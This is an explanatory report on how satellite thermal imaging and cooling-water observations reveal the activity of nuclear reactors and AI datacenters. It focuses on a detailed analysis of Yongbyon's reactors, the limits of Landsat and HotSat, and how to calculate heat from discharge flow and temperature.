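# Thermal Infrared and Cooling Signatures of Nuclear Reactors and AI Datacenters

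## Why does waste heat reveal activity, and how is it observed?

Waste heat is the heat that a plant or datacenter must release to its surroundings to keep operating. Nuclear reactors and the datacenters that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models release tens to thousands of megawatts of it. An operator can roof over the machinery and fence off the site, but the heat still has to go into the air or a body of water, where an outsider may be able to detect it. Analysts have long watched Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear research centre, in this way, and some now point thermal cameras at computing sites.

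### Where the heat comes from

Nearly all the electricity a datacenter uses becomes heat. Current heats the chips and wiring, friction turns the motion of fan-driven air into heat, and the data sent out carry away almost no energy. A datacenter that draws 100 megawatts must therefore get rid of very nearly 100 megawatts of heat, so anyone who could measure all the heat would also know the power. Generators on the site complicate this estimate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes how OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was to start on gas-fired generation at the site before drawing on the grid. Gas turbines also give off a great deal of heat, which an observer has to separate from the computers' heat.

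A reactor's heat comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei in the fuel. Thermal power is the rate at which the core produces heat, and electrical power is what the generator delivers to the grid. A typical power station converts about a third of its thermal power into electrical power, so a plant with 1,000 megawatts of electrical output has a thermal power of about 3,000 megawatts and releases the remaining 2,000 at the site as waste heat. A reactor that makes plutonium need not generate electricity, and if it doesn't, all of its heat is waste heat. The "e" in the name of Yongbyon's "5MWe" reactor means that the figure is electrical output, and the reactor's thermal power is several times larger.

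Reactors and datacenters both keep giving off heat after they stop work. Radioactive decay in the fuel produces 6 or 7 per cent of full thermal power just after a reactor shuts down, and around 0.5 per cent after one day. Idle servers that are switched on still draw power.

### How the heat leaves

In an AI datacenter, liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, then leaves the rack and transfers its heat to a loop of water, which carries it to equipment outdoors. According to Epoch AI, datacenters use this arrangement because a current rack of AI processors uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other datacenters, and air alone cannot carry that much heat away. This power density is also why the cooling equipment is outside, where it is visible from above.

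Reactors and datacenters choose among the same few ways of handing heat to the environment, and each leaves a different trace.

Once-through cooling, which many reactors use, takes water from a river, lake or sea and returns it warmer. An outside observer can detect the plume of warm water that spreads from the outfall and fades as it mixes. Epoch AI mentions this method for datacenters only in a footnote, noting that it can harm wildlife and that the Clean Water Act regulates it in the United States.

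An evaporative cooling tower exposes warm water to moving air so that some of it evaporates. A kilogram of water that evaporates carries away nearly sixty times as much heat as a kilogram that warms by 10 °C in a once-through system. Large power stations often have tall towers in which warm air rises without fans, while mechanical-draft towers are lower and use fans. In a datacenter, the tower usually works with a water-cooled chiller, a refrigeration unit that moves heat from the building's water into the tower's. Water vapour is invisible, so the white plume above a tower is a cloud of droplets. These form only when the moist exhaust meets air cold or damp enough to condense it, so a tower at full load may show no plume on a hot, dry afternoon.

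Air-cooled chillers also refrigerate the building's water, but they release the heat by blowing outside air over hot coils. That heat includes the electrical energy the compressors use. A dry cooler has no compressor and blows air over pipes of warm water, which works only while the air is colder than the water. Both machines look like rows of fans from above and can be hard to tell apart in a satellite image. Neither makes a plume, but an outside observer may be able to detect warm metal around the fans and, if the image is sharp enough, the motion of the blades.

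Thermal cameras on satellites barely detect the hot exhaust air itself. To record the ground, they work at wavelengths to which air is nearly transparent, so they detect the coils, casings and roofs that the heat has warmed. A thermal image of an air-cooled site therefore misses most of the heat the site releases.

### From radiance to temperature

Every surface emits radiation, and warmer surfaces emit more. At everyday temperatures most of this radiation is infrared, with a peak near a wavelength of 10 micrometres, about twenty times the wavelength of green light. A satellite sensor measures radiance, the radiation that reaches it from a given direction in a given band of wavelengths. Analysts calculate surface temperature from radiance in four steps.

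1. The detector's raw counts become radiance by comparison with a reference source of known temperature.
2. Planck's law, which gives the radiance B(T) of an ideal emitter at temperature T, converts radiance into a "brightness temperature": the temperature an ideal emitter would need to produce the same signal.
3. The analyst corrects for the air in between, which absorbs some of the ground's radiation and adds some of its own.
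4. The analyst corrects for emissivity, which measures how strongly the surface radiates compared with an ideal emitter at the same temperature.

A single equation holds the last two corrections:

L = τ[εB(T) + (1 − ε)S] + A

Here L is the radiance at the sensor, τ the fraction of radiation that gets through the air, ε the surface's emissivity, S the sky's radiation falling on the surface, which reflects part of it, and A the air's own emission towards the satellite. The analyst gets τ, S and A from weather data and ε from a map or table of materials, then solves for T.

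Emissivity is the largest source of error, because it depends on the material and the analyst usually has to guess it. At 11 micrometres, a surface near 27 °C radiates about 1.5 per cent more for each degree it warms. If the analyst assumes an emissivity of 0.95 for a roof that really has 0.90, the roof will seem about 3.5 °C too cold, or somewhat less because it also reflects radiation from the sky. The error is far larger for bare metal. The mission catalogue eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* reproduces test images taken from an aircraft over north-west England, in which buildings that probably have metal roofs appear nearly black regardless of the activity inside. Because paint changes a roof's emissivity, repainting can be mistaken for a change in activity.

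Weather alters the real temperature of the surface as well as the reading. Wind cools a roof, so leaking heat that keeps it 5 °C above the air on a still night may keep it only 2 °C above in a stiff breeze. Sunlight warms dark roofs and tarmac far more than most indoor machinery does, and they stay warm into the evening because of thermal inertia, the tendency of water, metal and buildings to warm and cool slowly. In the same English images, small lakes with no industry to heat them look bright at night because they cool more slowly than the land. Humid air absorbs more of the ground's radiation, which reduces the contrast between warm and cool surfaces, and cloud blocks that radiation completely.

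Comparison within a scene removes some of these errors. For a study of Yongbyon, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, converted satellite readings to surface temperatures and then normalised them so that images from March and August could be compared. Normalising removes seasonal differences but not the effects of roofs, and CSIS warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* that the valley's terrain and heat-absorbing roofs can mask or exaggerate a building's signature.

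### What fits in a pixel

The CSIS study used Landsat 8 and Landsat 9, US government satellites whose thermal pixels measure about 100 metres on a side. The main commercial alternative is HotSat, a series of small satellites from the British company SatVu. Its pixels measure 3.5 metres on a side, so about 800 of them fit in one Landsat pixel. SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, told The National (2026) that HotSat images can show a vehicle, while Landsat images can show a building.

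| | Landsat 8 and 9 | HotSat |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal pixel | about 100 m | 3.5 m straight down, 6.8 m at a 45° angle |
| Wavelengths | about 10.6–12.5 micrometres (long-wave) | 3.7–5 micrometres at night, 4.5–5 by day (mid-wave) |
| Time between passes | about 8 days for the pair | 1–2 days for one satellite |
| Width of a scene | about 185 km | about 4.5 km |

The HotSat figures come from the European Space Agency's (ESA) *About HotSat-1*, which covers the first satellite of the series. The satellite cannot achieve its finest resolution and its shortest revisit time together. To image a site every day, it has to look sideways at up to 45°, where the pixel widens to 6.8 metres and only about 200 of them fit in a Landsat pixel.

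Pixel size matters because a pixel that covers both a hot object and cooler surroundings, called a mixed pixel, records their average. Suppose a bank of coolers occupies 1,000 square metres, a tenth of a Landsat pixel, and is 5 °C warmer than the ground around it. The pixel then appears 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 °C warmer than its neighbours. (The sensor averages radiance, not temperature, but for small differences the results are nearly the same.) If the bank straddles the corner of four pixels, each may appear little more than a tenth of a degree warmer. Landsat's detectors can register half a degree, but grass, gravel and roofing ordinarily differ from one another by more than that, so the coolers can't be distinguished from the background.

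An analyst also can't work out a heat source's size and temperature from the pixel's average. A patch 25 °C warmer than its surroundings that fills a fiftieth of the pixel raises the average by almost the same half-degree, and so does slightly warmer gravel across the whole pixel. In a HotSat image, the same bank of coolers would cover about 80 pixels, and most of them would show the full 5 °C difference, which is above the 2 °C that ESA gives as the sensor's threshold.

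The mid-wave band's shorter wavelengths allow a sharper picture from a telescope of the same size, and its signal rises more than twice as fast with temperature as the signal in Landsat's band, which makes hot objects stand out. But reflected sunlight is much stronger in the mid-wave band, so HotSat uses a filter to narrow its band by day. SatVu's standard product also does not give temperatures. According to SatVu's *Thermal Imagery*, the pixel values are relative, with zero set to the coldest pixel in each image. A value of 500 on Monday and 500 on Friday may therefore represent different temperatures, so a reader can safely compare only the pattern within each image.

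### Which satellites are working in late 2026

HotSat-1 failed in December 2023, six months after launch. HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) *Satellite* register listed it as operational by 1 July. The register gives it an orbit that crosses the equator at local noon, when interference from the sun is near its worst, but the other half of each orbit passes over at around midnight, a better time to look for man-made heat. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that SatVu opened the satellite to paying customers at the end of June. WMO's *Space-based Capabilities (OSCAR/Space)* dates the launch of HotSat-3 to 1 October, and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reports that its first images came out in early December. No HotSat took images between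 the failure of HotSat-1 and the launch of HotSat-2, more than two years later, so the series has no images for comparison from 2024 or 2025, when companies were building the first very large AI campuses.

Landsat has a long archive of thermal images. Landsat 9 took the optical image in NASA's *Floodwaters Overwhelm Thailand* (2026) on 2 October 2026, so the satellite was active then, but the image doesn't show whether its separate thermal sensor was working. Terra, an older satellite that carried a thermal imager called ASTER with 90-metre pixels, stopped science observations on 1 December, as announced in NASA's *Terra Science Ends on December 1, 2026*. Among newer satellites, the four in Greece's Hellenic Fire System, which produced the image in ESA's *First light from the Hellenic Fire System* (2026), are used to detect wildfires. Hydrosat (2026) announced a constellation in September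 that would provide daily thermal coverage, but it is still a plan.

### Three inferences

Heat evidence can support three kinds of conclusion, and they get harder in order.

The easiest thing to learn from waste heat is that a site is active. On 25 April 2026, HotSat-2 recorded heat at the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba, two days before the government announced that it was refining domestic crude. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports the case, which is a fair example of what a single image can show. However, SatVu sells the imagery and chose which success to publish, and a refinery's furnaces run hundreds of degrees hotter than a chiller or a reactor's cooling water.

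An analyst next wants to know the site's load, which is the power it is drawing or the heat it is releasing at a given moment. This differs from its cooling capacity, the most heat that the installed equipment could remove. SatVu also stated that the Gorgon gas plant in Australia was running at 50 per cent of capacity, but gave no method. Counting how many of several identical units are warm might support such a figure. Surface temperature alone would not, because 1,000 square metres of equipment 5 °C above its surroundings radiates only about 30 kilowatts more than it would at their temperature, while the air blowing through it may carry away megawatts.

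The purpose of the activity is the hardest thing to determine from heat. CSIS notes that thermal images cannot distinguish a reactor under maintenance from one producing plutonium for weapons. At an AI datacenter, the equivalent problem is distinguishing a training run, the sustained computation that sets or adjusts a model's parameters, from inference, which is running a trained model to produce outputs. Both use similar chips and give off the same kind of heat. Heat could distinguish them, if at all, only by how the load rises and falls over time, and a satellite that passes every day or two records very little of that variation.

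## How did analysts tell whether the Yongbyon reactor was running?

North Korea has made plutonium for its weapons in Yongbyon's 5 MWe reactor since the 1980s. Carbon dioxide carries heat from the graphite core to boilers, and the steam drives a turbine in a neighbouring hall. *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024), an analysis on the website 38 North, gives the reactor's thermal power as 25 megawatts and its yield as up to 6 kilograms of plutonium per year of operation, about enough for one bomb. To estimate the size of the arsenal, analysts therefore have to work out when the reactor ran.

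Analysts have rarely been able to check their conclusions about the reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, kept inspectors at Yongbyon from November 1994 to December 2002 and from July 2007 to April 2009, but they were there to confirm that the reactor stayed off. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) states that the agency cannot confirm whether the site's facilities are operating without access to them. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the agency was still relying on satellite images and open sources in November 2026. When analysts call the reactor "known" to be running, they usually mean that several signs observed remotely agree.

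### From the cooling tower to the river

Until 2008 the reactor released its waste heat through an evaporative cooling tower, and analysts looked for the white plume above it. They could sometimes compare the plume with other evidence. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, toured the reactor in January 2004 and found it running. In April 2005 the plume disappeared from commercial satellite images, and on 11 May North Korea announced that it had removed 8,000 fuel rods from the core.

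On 27 June 2008, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of invited television crews as a gesture in disarmament talks. The reactor had been off for almost a year, so the demolition did not interrupt its operation, but it removed the most visible sign of whether the reactor was running.

When North Korea restarted the reactor in 2013, it used once-through cooling instead of rebuilding the ruined cooling tower. Pumps draw water from the Kuryong River, and a pipe returns it downstream. *Nuclear Safety Under Strain* (Shin, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) describes a reservoir behind a low dam that supplies this reactor and a newer one next to it, each through its own pump house. Foreign visitors last saw the plant in 2010, before the restart, so no outsider has compared the signs of operation in the river with readings in the control room.

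The most common sign is foam or turbulence where the discharge pipe meets the river. It shows that a pump is running, usually to remove heat, although a crew testing the pipes would produce the same picture. If the river is frozen but the water below the pipe is open, the discharge is probably warm. A long open channel is better evidence of this than a small hole at the pipe, because fast-moving water also resists freezing. Steam from the turbine building suggests that the boilers are hot.

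The clearest winter evidence came from a satellite image taken on 22 January 2017. *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility*, by Liu and Bermudez, describes the river as almost completely frozen except for a plume of open water running downstream from the reactor's outlet. Analysts had reported preparations for a restart four days before the image was taken, and Liu and Bermudez concluded from the plume that the reactor was very likely running. They could not estimate its power without knowing how much water was flowing and how much the reactor had warmed it.

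### Conflicting signs in 2018 and 2021

The evidence was much harder to interpret the following year. Albright and Burkhard (2018), in *North Korea Continues Expanding Its Reactor Capability for Making Plutonium*, could not determine from the images available in early April whether the reactor was running. On 31 July, a satellite recorded a weak flow from the outfall pipe. Analysts concluded in 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* that the reactor was most likely off and that its operators were removing heat left over from earlier operation.

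That is physically reasonable, because three or four months after a shutdown, radioactive decay in the fuel produces around a thousandth of the reactor's full thermal power. Here that would be about 25 kilowatts, which a trickle of water could carry away. But the image showed only the size of the flow. Running the reactor at very low power might have required just as little water, and so might testing the cooling system, which workers were modifying at the time.

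The same modifications had led 38 North's analysts to suspect concealment. They had thought that a new pump house might serve as a second outfall that would make the discharge harder to see, and they had reported a subtle swirl in the water beside it. After water began flowing from the old pipe again, 38 North said the swirl may have been the boundary between still water in a freshly dredged lagoon and the muddier river. An analyst who mistook the swirl for cooling water might have reported that the reactor was running when it was off.

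The signs conflicted in August 2021. An image from 25 August showed water entering the river through a new channel, which matched a recent IAEA report that the reactor seemed to have restarted. However, 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* notes that no steam was coming from the turbine building, although it had during earlier periods of operation. 38 North's October follow-up, *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2021), found that the discharge was present from 25 August to at least 9 September, absent on 1 October and back on 2 October. There was still no steam, and nobody had seen deliveries of the carbon dioxide that the reactor needs as coolant.

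Missing steam is weak evidence that a reactor is off. Droplets form slowly in warm air, and operators who want plutonium may be able to condense the steam without sending it through the turbine. Warm weather can't fully explain the missing steam, though, because analysts had seen steam over the same building on 31 August 2013, at the first restart without a cooling tower. The missing discharge on 1 October is easier to explain, since 38 North notes that the discharge often stops and starts while the reactor is running. If the reactor was running that day, anyone with only that day's image would have wrongly concluded that it was off.

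Thermal images showed that the water was warm. *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Yongbyon* (2021), from CSIS's Korea project, Beyond Parallel, used images from 12 September, 23 October and 16 November. It found temperature differences of up to 4 °C in the river, with the warmest water near the mouth of the discharge channel. The pattern was clearest in the September image, which ASTER took at about 10.30 at night, when the land had cooled and there was no sunlight to heat the water. Beyond Parallel also mentions "probable steam exhaust" from the turbine hall in ordinary images from the previous few months. This conflicts with 38 North's account unless the steam first appeared after early October, which is possible because the weather was getting colder.

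The evidence was much stronger by winter. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* reports that on 27 January and 4 February 2022 the river was frozen except for a semicircle of open water at the outfall, where Landsat recorded water up to 3 °C warmer than its surroundings. Snow had also melted on the roofs of other buildings at the site, but the analysts gave that little weight because those roofs were dark and sheltered from the north-west wind, so sunshine and ordinary indoor heating could have melted it.

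### A second reactor on the same river

The newer reactor stands just downstream. North Korean officials told Hecker in 2010 that it was an experimental light-water reactor, cooled by ordinary water, with a thermal power of 100 megawatts. It looked finished from outside by 2013, then showed little sign of use for years. From 2021, small flows of water appeared intermittently at one outlet. In October 2023, a much larger flow began at a second outlet, 35 to 40 metres to the south.

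Lewis and Schmerler logged every image they consulted for *North Korea's ELWR Now Appears Operating*. All 58 images from 10 October to 21 December show the discharge. Images from the days before are less consistent. On 4 October, a sharp image from the American company Maxar shows the discharge, but a coarser one from Planet Labs does not. The discharge may have started between the two images, or the Planet Labs image may have been too coarse to show it.

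In mid-December, the outflow from the reactor's cooling system was warm enough to melt ice in the river and give off steam in the cold air. From this, the IAEA inferred that the reactor had reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. However, warm water shows only that something was heating the cooling system. Before a new reactor starts up, engineers normally carry out a hot functional test, in which they use pumps and heaters to bring the system to working temperature without any nuclear reaction, and this also produces warm water.

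*Satellite Imagery Analysis of Yongbyon Experimental Light Water Reactor (ELWR)*, a 2024 study by the South Korean researchers Ha, Hwang and Koh, reviewed 318 images going back to 2010. In a Landsat image from 24 December 2023, the river's surface was about 6 °C warmer near the outfall than upstream. The reactor itself was only about 1 °C warmer than the ground around it. The researchers concluded that the reactor might be in an early stage of operation or still under test.

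HotSat-1 had shown a similar contrast in finer detail shortly before it failed. 38 North used its images from 28 October, 23 November and 6 December 2023. Three signs suggested that the 5 MWe reactor was running: the reactor building and turbine hall were hot, steam was rising from the hall, and the night image of 6 December showed a warm plume in the river. At the light-water reactor the plume was warmer and larger, but the dome and turbine hall gave off little heat, and the only distinct hot spot was the electrical switchyard. The switchyard would be warm whether the plant was drawing power from the grid to run tests or sending power out.

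The dome's concrete shell, which the older reactor lacks, is about 0.9 metres thick, and 38 North doubted that it could hide the heat of a reactor at full power. But if the air inside were 40 °C warmer than the air outside, concrete that thick would let through only about 60 watts per square metre. That would warm the outer surface by a few degrees in still air and by less in wind. A cool dome is therefore consistent with a reactor running at low power, a test without fuel and, perhaps, ordinary operation.

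The warm river water is not decisive evidence either, because the older reactor's plume ran along the bank as far as what may be the newer one's intake, so some of the 6 °C may have come from upstream. The duration of the flow is stronger evidence of nuclear operation, since the strong outflow lasted for five months and a hot functional test usually takes weeks.

The pattern after that was irregular:

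| Period | Light-water reactor's outflow |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2023 to mid-March 2024 | Almost continuous |
| Mid-March to mid-April 2024 | Stopped for about 30 days |
| Mid-April to August 2024 | Intermittent |
| August 2024 to early August 2025 | On and off; the IAEA judged that the reactor ran about 70 per cent of the time |
| 9 August to 23 November 2025 | None visible, except around 13 November |
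| From 24 November 2025 | Steady at first; visible again in images from March 2026 |

The figures from August 2024 to December 2025 come from *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025), which combines IAEA statements with original image analysis. It also reports that on 5 December 2025 snow had melted around the outfall and slightly on the turbine building's roof. The March 2026 entry comes from Daily NK's *Satellite imagery shows Yongbyon nuclear complex in active modernization phase*.

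Analysts draw opposite conclusions from this record. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (November 2025) treats the repeated stoppages as evidence that the reactor was still in tests before fuel loading. The IAEA described it as in "stable operation" until early August 2025. The stoppages don't favour either view, because new reactors start and stop often both in those tests and in their first years with fuel. The long periods of warm discharge favour the IAEA's view, because a reactor without fuel has only its pumps and heaters to supply heat. An estimate of the heat in the water would be a better guide, but it requires the flow rate, which these images don't provide.

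The reason for the August 2025 stoppage is just as uncertain. Burkhard and Bridges suggest that North Korea may have used the time to replace the fuel. Floods that summer had also breached the dam that holds back the reactors' cooling water, although 38 North saw no sign that the flooding interrupted either reactor.

Assessments of the older reactor agree much more closely. Burkhard and Bridges report IAEA findings that it shut down for refuelling in August 2024 and began its seventh operating cycle in mid-October. 38 North's January update, *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), gives the pause as three months, a little longer than the IAEA's dates imply, and cites the return of full discharge as evidence of the restart. On 5 December 2025, hot water was flowing from the outfall and steam was rising from the turbine building. Radio Free Asia's *Satellite imagery reveals increased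 activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026) reports discharge on 12 March and 25 April 2026, as well as in many other images since January.

The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, gave similar assessments through the first half of 2026. In March he cited indications that the light-water reactor was operating again after its shutdown, India Strategic reported. In Seoul in April, he spoke of "a rapid increase in the operations" of the Yongbyon reactor (Euronews, 2026). It isn't clear what had increased, since the older 5 MWe reactor had by all accounts been running since October 2024 and none of the published signs measures its power. By June the agency believed that this reactor was still operating, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*.

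### A test with 29 Landsat images

Most of this thermal evidence comes from a few images that analysts chose to support an assessment. CSIS came closest to a systematic test. It calculated and normalised surface temperatures from Landsat 8 and 9 images taken between January 2022 and March 2024, then compared the patterns at the reactors with what other sources reported for the same dates. Its main source was the UN Panel of Experts, which monitored sanctions on North Korea until a Russian veto ended its mandate in 2024. CSIS also used published analyses of ordinary satellite images and its own interviews.

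The researchers sorted the patterns by eye into strong, weak and indistinguishable, without a stated temperature threshold. A strong pattern could be a warm reactor building or warm water downstream, at either reactor. The months that CSIS assigns to a category divide as follows:

| Status according to other sources | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | No distinguishable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 8 | 7 | 1 |
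| Interrupted | 0 | 2 | 1 |

These 19 cases are fewer than the 29 images in the study. One image a month would have given 27, and CSIS doesn't explain the extra two. Eight months, including March 2024, appear in none of the categories. According to a caption in CSIS's first instalment, the reactors showed no significant pattern on 13 March 2024. The IAEA recorded no long shutdown of the 5 MWe reactor then, so March 2024 was probably a second operating month without a pattern.

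The study's main weakness as a test of activity is that Landsat often missed a running reactor. If only strong patterns count as detections, Landsat detected activity in 8 of the 16 months when the reactor was operating. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 25 to 75 per cent. On 22 July 2022, the reactor area was clearly warm in the Landsat image, and an ordinary image from the same day showed cooling water entering the river. On 7 February 2023, Landsat detected nothing at the reactor, although an image from three days earlier had shown the discharge.

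CSIS thinks the most likely cause is the sensor's lack of sensitivity. It also suggests that reported operating dates may be slightly wrong and that a building needs hours or days to warm up after a restart. Evidence from November 2023 supports the first explanation. CSIS put that month in the weak group, but 38 North found a strong heat signature at the 5 MWe reactor in HotSat-1 images, one of which dates from 23 November. The 100-metre pixels had apparently averaged the reactor's heat with its cooler surroundings, while 3.5-metre pixels could separate the two. Coarse pixels can also include heat from nearby buildings. For example, a foundry was the warmest object near the reactor in July 2023, another of the strong months.

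CSIS emphasises that it found no false positives and concludes that a strong pattern makes it reasonable to judge the reactors likely to be running. But only three images could have produced a false positive. If the true false-positive rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors in three images would be (1 − p)³, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches 0.63. At the usual 95 per cent level, the result is therefore compatible with a method that wrongly reports activity at an idle reactor 63 per cent of the time. The true rate may be lower, but the study includes too few shutdowns to rule out one that high.

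CSIS dates one of the three interruptions to April 2023 in one sentence and to April 2022 in the next, and it cites a 38 North article from April 2023 for the details. April 2022 is also on its list of months with a strong thermal signal. If the interruption took place in 2022, the study may contain a false positive, although it reports finding none.

The image's date, 17 April, is also confusing. Landsat 8 and 9 together pass over Yongbyon every eight days, and counting from the study's other dated images, one of them passed on 17 April 2022 but neither did on 17 April 2023. The researchers may have compared an image from 2022 with an interruption in 2023. According to the chronology that CSIS quotes, water stopped flowing by early April, resumed on the 12th and stopped again on the 20th, so it would have been flowing on the 17th anyway.

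The second case, from 11 November 2022, falls between a 2 November image that shows discharge and an interruption that CSIS's sources date to "mid-November". Only the third case, from 27 September 2023, is well documented. The reactor showed no distinct heat that day, and the UN panel, American and South Korean officials and the IAEA all dated a shutdown to about that time. The IAEA says it lasted up to 26 days. If only this case is counted, the upper bound on the false-positive rate rises from 63 to 95 per cent.

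This kind of test is difficult because the reactor rarely stops for long. Over roughly a year to August 2024, the IAEA recorded only that one long shutdown, plus eleven that lasted a few days each and that a monthly image would usually miss. Answering "running" every month without looking at any images would have been right in 16 of CSIS's 19 cases, while answering "running" for a strong pattern and "off" for anything else would have been right in 11. A strong pattern in Landsat images can still add to other evidence, but a weak one is a poor reason to conclude that the reactor has stopped.

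Sunlight can warm parts of the river and make the reactor appear to be running. When the water is low in winter, rocks and sand lie exposed or just below the surface, and the sun warms them faster than it warms deep water. CSIS gives this as the likely cause of a concentrated warm patch south of the reactors on 11 January 2022. Just over two weeks later, CSIS treated warm water around the outfall as clear evidence of operation. The second judgement is sounder because the ice had an opening where the discharge entered, but analysts could not have distinguished discharge from solar heating using a Landsat pixel alone. Night images largely avoid this problem, but CSIS used daytime images for the examples it dates.

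### The reactor building that turned cold

Between April and August 2025, North Korea refurbished the 5 MWe reactor building. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) reports that workers resealed or replaced the roof and painted the outer walls, and that years of rust and soil disappeared from both. Warm water kept entering the river throughout the work, but afterward the building looked cold in Landsat images.

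Bruce Songhak Chung, a remote-sensing specialist at the Korea Institute for Security Strategy, published the temperatures in two articles for Daily NK, a news outlet that covers North Korea. On 25 April 2025, before most of the work, the reactor area measured 22–23 °C against a local average of 19 °C. On 3 November it measured 3–4 °C, below the local average, while the water near the outfall was at 8 °C. Chung's second article adds that on 21 December the building was at −5 to −6 °C and the river at 0 to −1 °C. On 22 January 2026 the building was at −14 to −15 °C, about the same as the forest across the river.

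Chung infers that North Korea fitted thermal cladding, panels of insulating material such as urethane foam, to the walls and roof. The images show new surfaces but not the material beneath them. Chung leaves open whether the purpose was to save energy or to avoid detection by infrared satellites, but leans towards the latter in the first article.

Some of the readings are less strange than they seem. Liquid river water stays close to 0 °C however cold the air gets, and the reactor was warming this river. Almost any unheated roof would therefore be colder than the river on a freezing morning. Chung puts the surrounding area at −2 to −7 °C on the December date, and the building was within that range. The reactor also wasn't reliably warm in winter before the renovation. CSIS found a very weak pattern in January 2022, nothing in February 2023 and only slight warmth in January 2024. The November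 reading is harder to dismiss, because the building was colder than its surroundings on a mild day.

Chung's before-and-after comparison also compares a spring morning with mornings in late autumn and winter, and the renovation changed the colour of the roof. Landsat passes over in mid-morning, when sunlight has already begun to warm dark surfaces. On a clear November morning at this latitude, the sun might deliver about 400 watts per square metre. An old, dirty roof that absorbs 80 per cent of this would take in 160 watts per square metre more than a bright one that absorbs 40 per cent. If a roof loses about 20 watts per square metre for each degree that it is warmer than the air, the old roof would be some 8 °C warmer than the new one, even if the reactor gave off the same heat. The true absorption figures are unknown, but an effect of this size could account for the change that Chung reports.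 Chung's first article mentions the bright new colour, but neither article considers how it would affect the roof's temperature.

If the roof's emissivity dropped and the analyst did not correct for it, the roof could also seem a few degrees too cold. But ordinary paint of any colour radiates about as well as rust or soil, so a large error would require bare metal or a metallic coating. Several neighbouring roofs changed in the same months, and a 100-metre pixel mixes them with the reactor's, so any effect of the new surfaces on the signal applied across much of the pixel.

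Insulation is also plausible, since the building is draughty, dates from the 1980s and stands in a country with hard winters. But it could hide very little of the reactor's heat. If leaking heat keeps a 1,000-square-metre roof 3 °C warmer than the air, the roof loses about 60 kilowatts, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the reactor's thermal power. Insulation can stop that loss, but the remaining heat still has to leave the plant, most of it through a pipe that analysts have watched for more than a decade.

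The best argument against deliberate heat suppression as the main purpose is that the outfall remained visible, as did steam from the turbine building on winter days. A concealment programme would more sensibly have started with those. The idea is not far-fetched, since CSIS had warned in 2024 that North Korea might use thermal camouflage, and a cold building could mislead an analyst who had only Landsat. But ordinary refurbishment, with a brighter roof and perhaps some insulation, explains the published readings without any intent to conceal, though it does not rule it out.

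Two observations could narrow the choice. One is a sharp thermal image taken on a winter night, which would remove the effect of sunlight. HotSat-2 passes over at around midnight. The other, simpler check is how long snow stays on the reactor's roof. Fresh snow has nearly the same high emissivity wherever it lies, and it hides the paint beneath it. If it now stays longer than it did in similar weather before 2025, less heat is coming through the roof. Burkhard and Bridges's image of 5 December 2025 showed snow. They described the melting on the light-water reactor's turbine building, but did not report whether the snow on the older reactor's roof had melted.

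## Can outsiders measure how much heat a plant gives off?

Analysts of Yongbyon could often tell that a reactor's cooling water was warm, and sometimes roughly how warm. To calculate the heat released, they also needed the water's flow rate, which satellites don't measure.

### Heat carried by water

The heat that a stream of cooling water carries away is

Q = ρ c V ΔT

Here Q is the heat in watts, ρ the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), c its specific heat capacity (about 4,190 joules to warm one kilogram by 1 °C), V the flow in cubic metres per second, and ΔT the temperature difference between the water leaving and entering the plant.

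If the older Yongbyon reactor runs at its full 25 megawatts and its pumps supply 0.5 cubic metres of water per second, the water leaves about 12 °C warmer than it came in. Once completely mixed into a river flowing at 20 cubic metres per second, that water warms the river by only about 0.3 °C, which is less than Landsat can detect.

Between the pipe and the point where the discharge has fully mixed with the river, the temperature depends on how much river water has joined the discharge. A reading 3 °C above the river's temperature could come from 25 megawatts heating 2 cubic metres of water per second, or from about 6 megawatts heating 0.5 cubic metres per second. An image may show the width of the warm stream, but calculating the flow also requires the stream's depth and speed.

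Once the plume spreads out, an analyst again needs to know its depth, because warm water floats and a thermal sensor detects radiation only from the top fraction of a millimetre. Jack Hills of Los Alamos National Laboratory, quoted in the Multispectral Thermal Imager Project's *Thermal Discharge at Power Plants*, explains that a plant's output can be calculated from the flow and temperature of the discharge before it mixes. After mixing, an analyst has to add up the extra warmth over the whole surface layer, whose thickness depends on the wind. A layer two metres thick holds twice as much heat as a one-metre layer with the same surface temperature. This total is only the heat stored in the water. To find the rate at which the plant supplies it, the analyst also needs to know how fast the layer loses heat or drifts away.

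In *Assessing Yongbyon Reactor Operations Using Landsat Thermal Infrared Satellite Imagery* (2024), the South Korean researchers Ha, Jeong and Koh tried to measure ΔT at Yongbyon's light-water reactor. They compared the river's temperature at the reactor's intake and outflow in five spring images from 2022 to 2024. On the two days when ordinary images showed a discharge, the outflow was 2.19 and 2.79 °C warmer than the intake. On the other three days it was 0.45 to 1.40 °C warmer. They had no ordinary image for one of those three days and assumed from the dates around it that there was no discharge.

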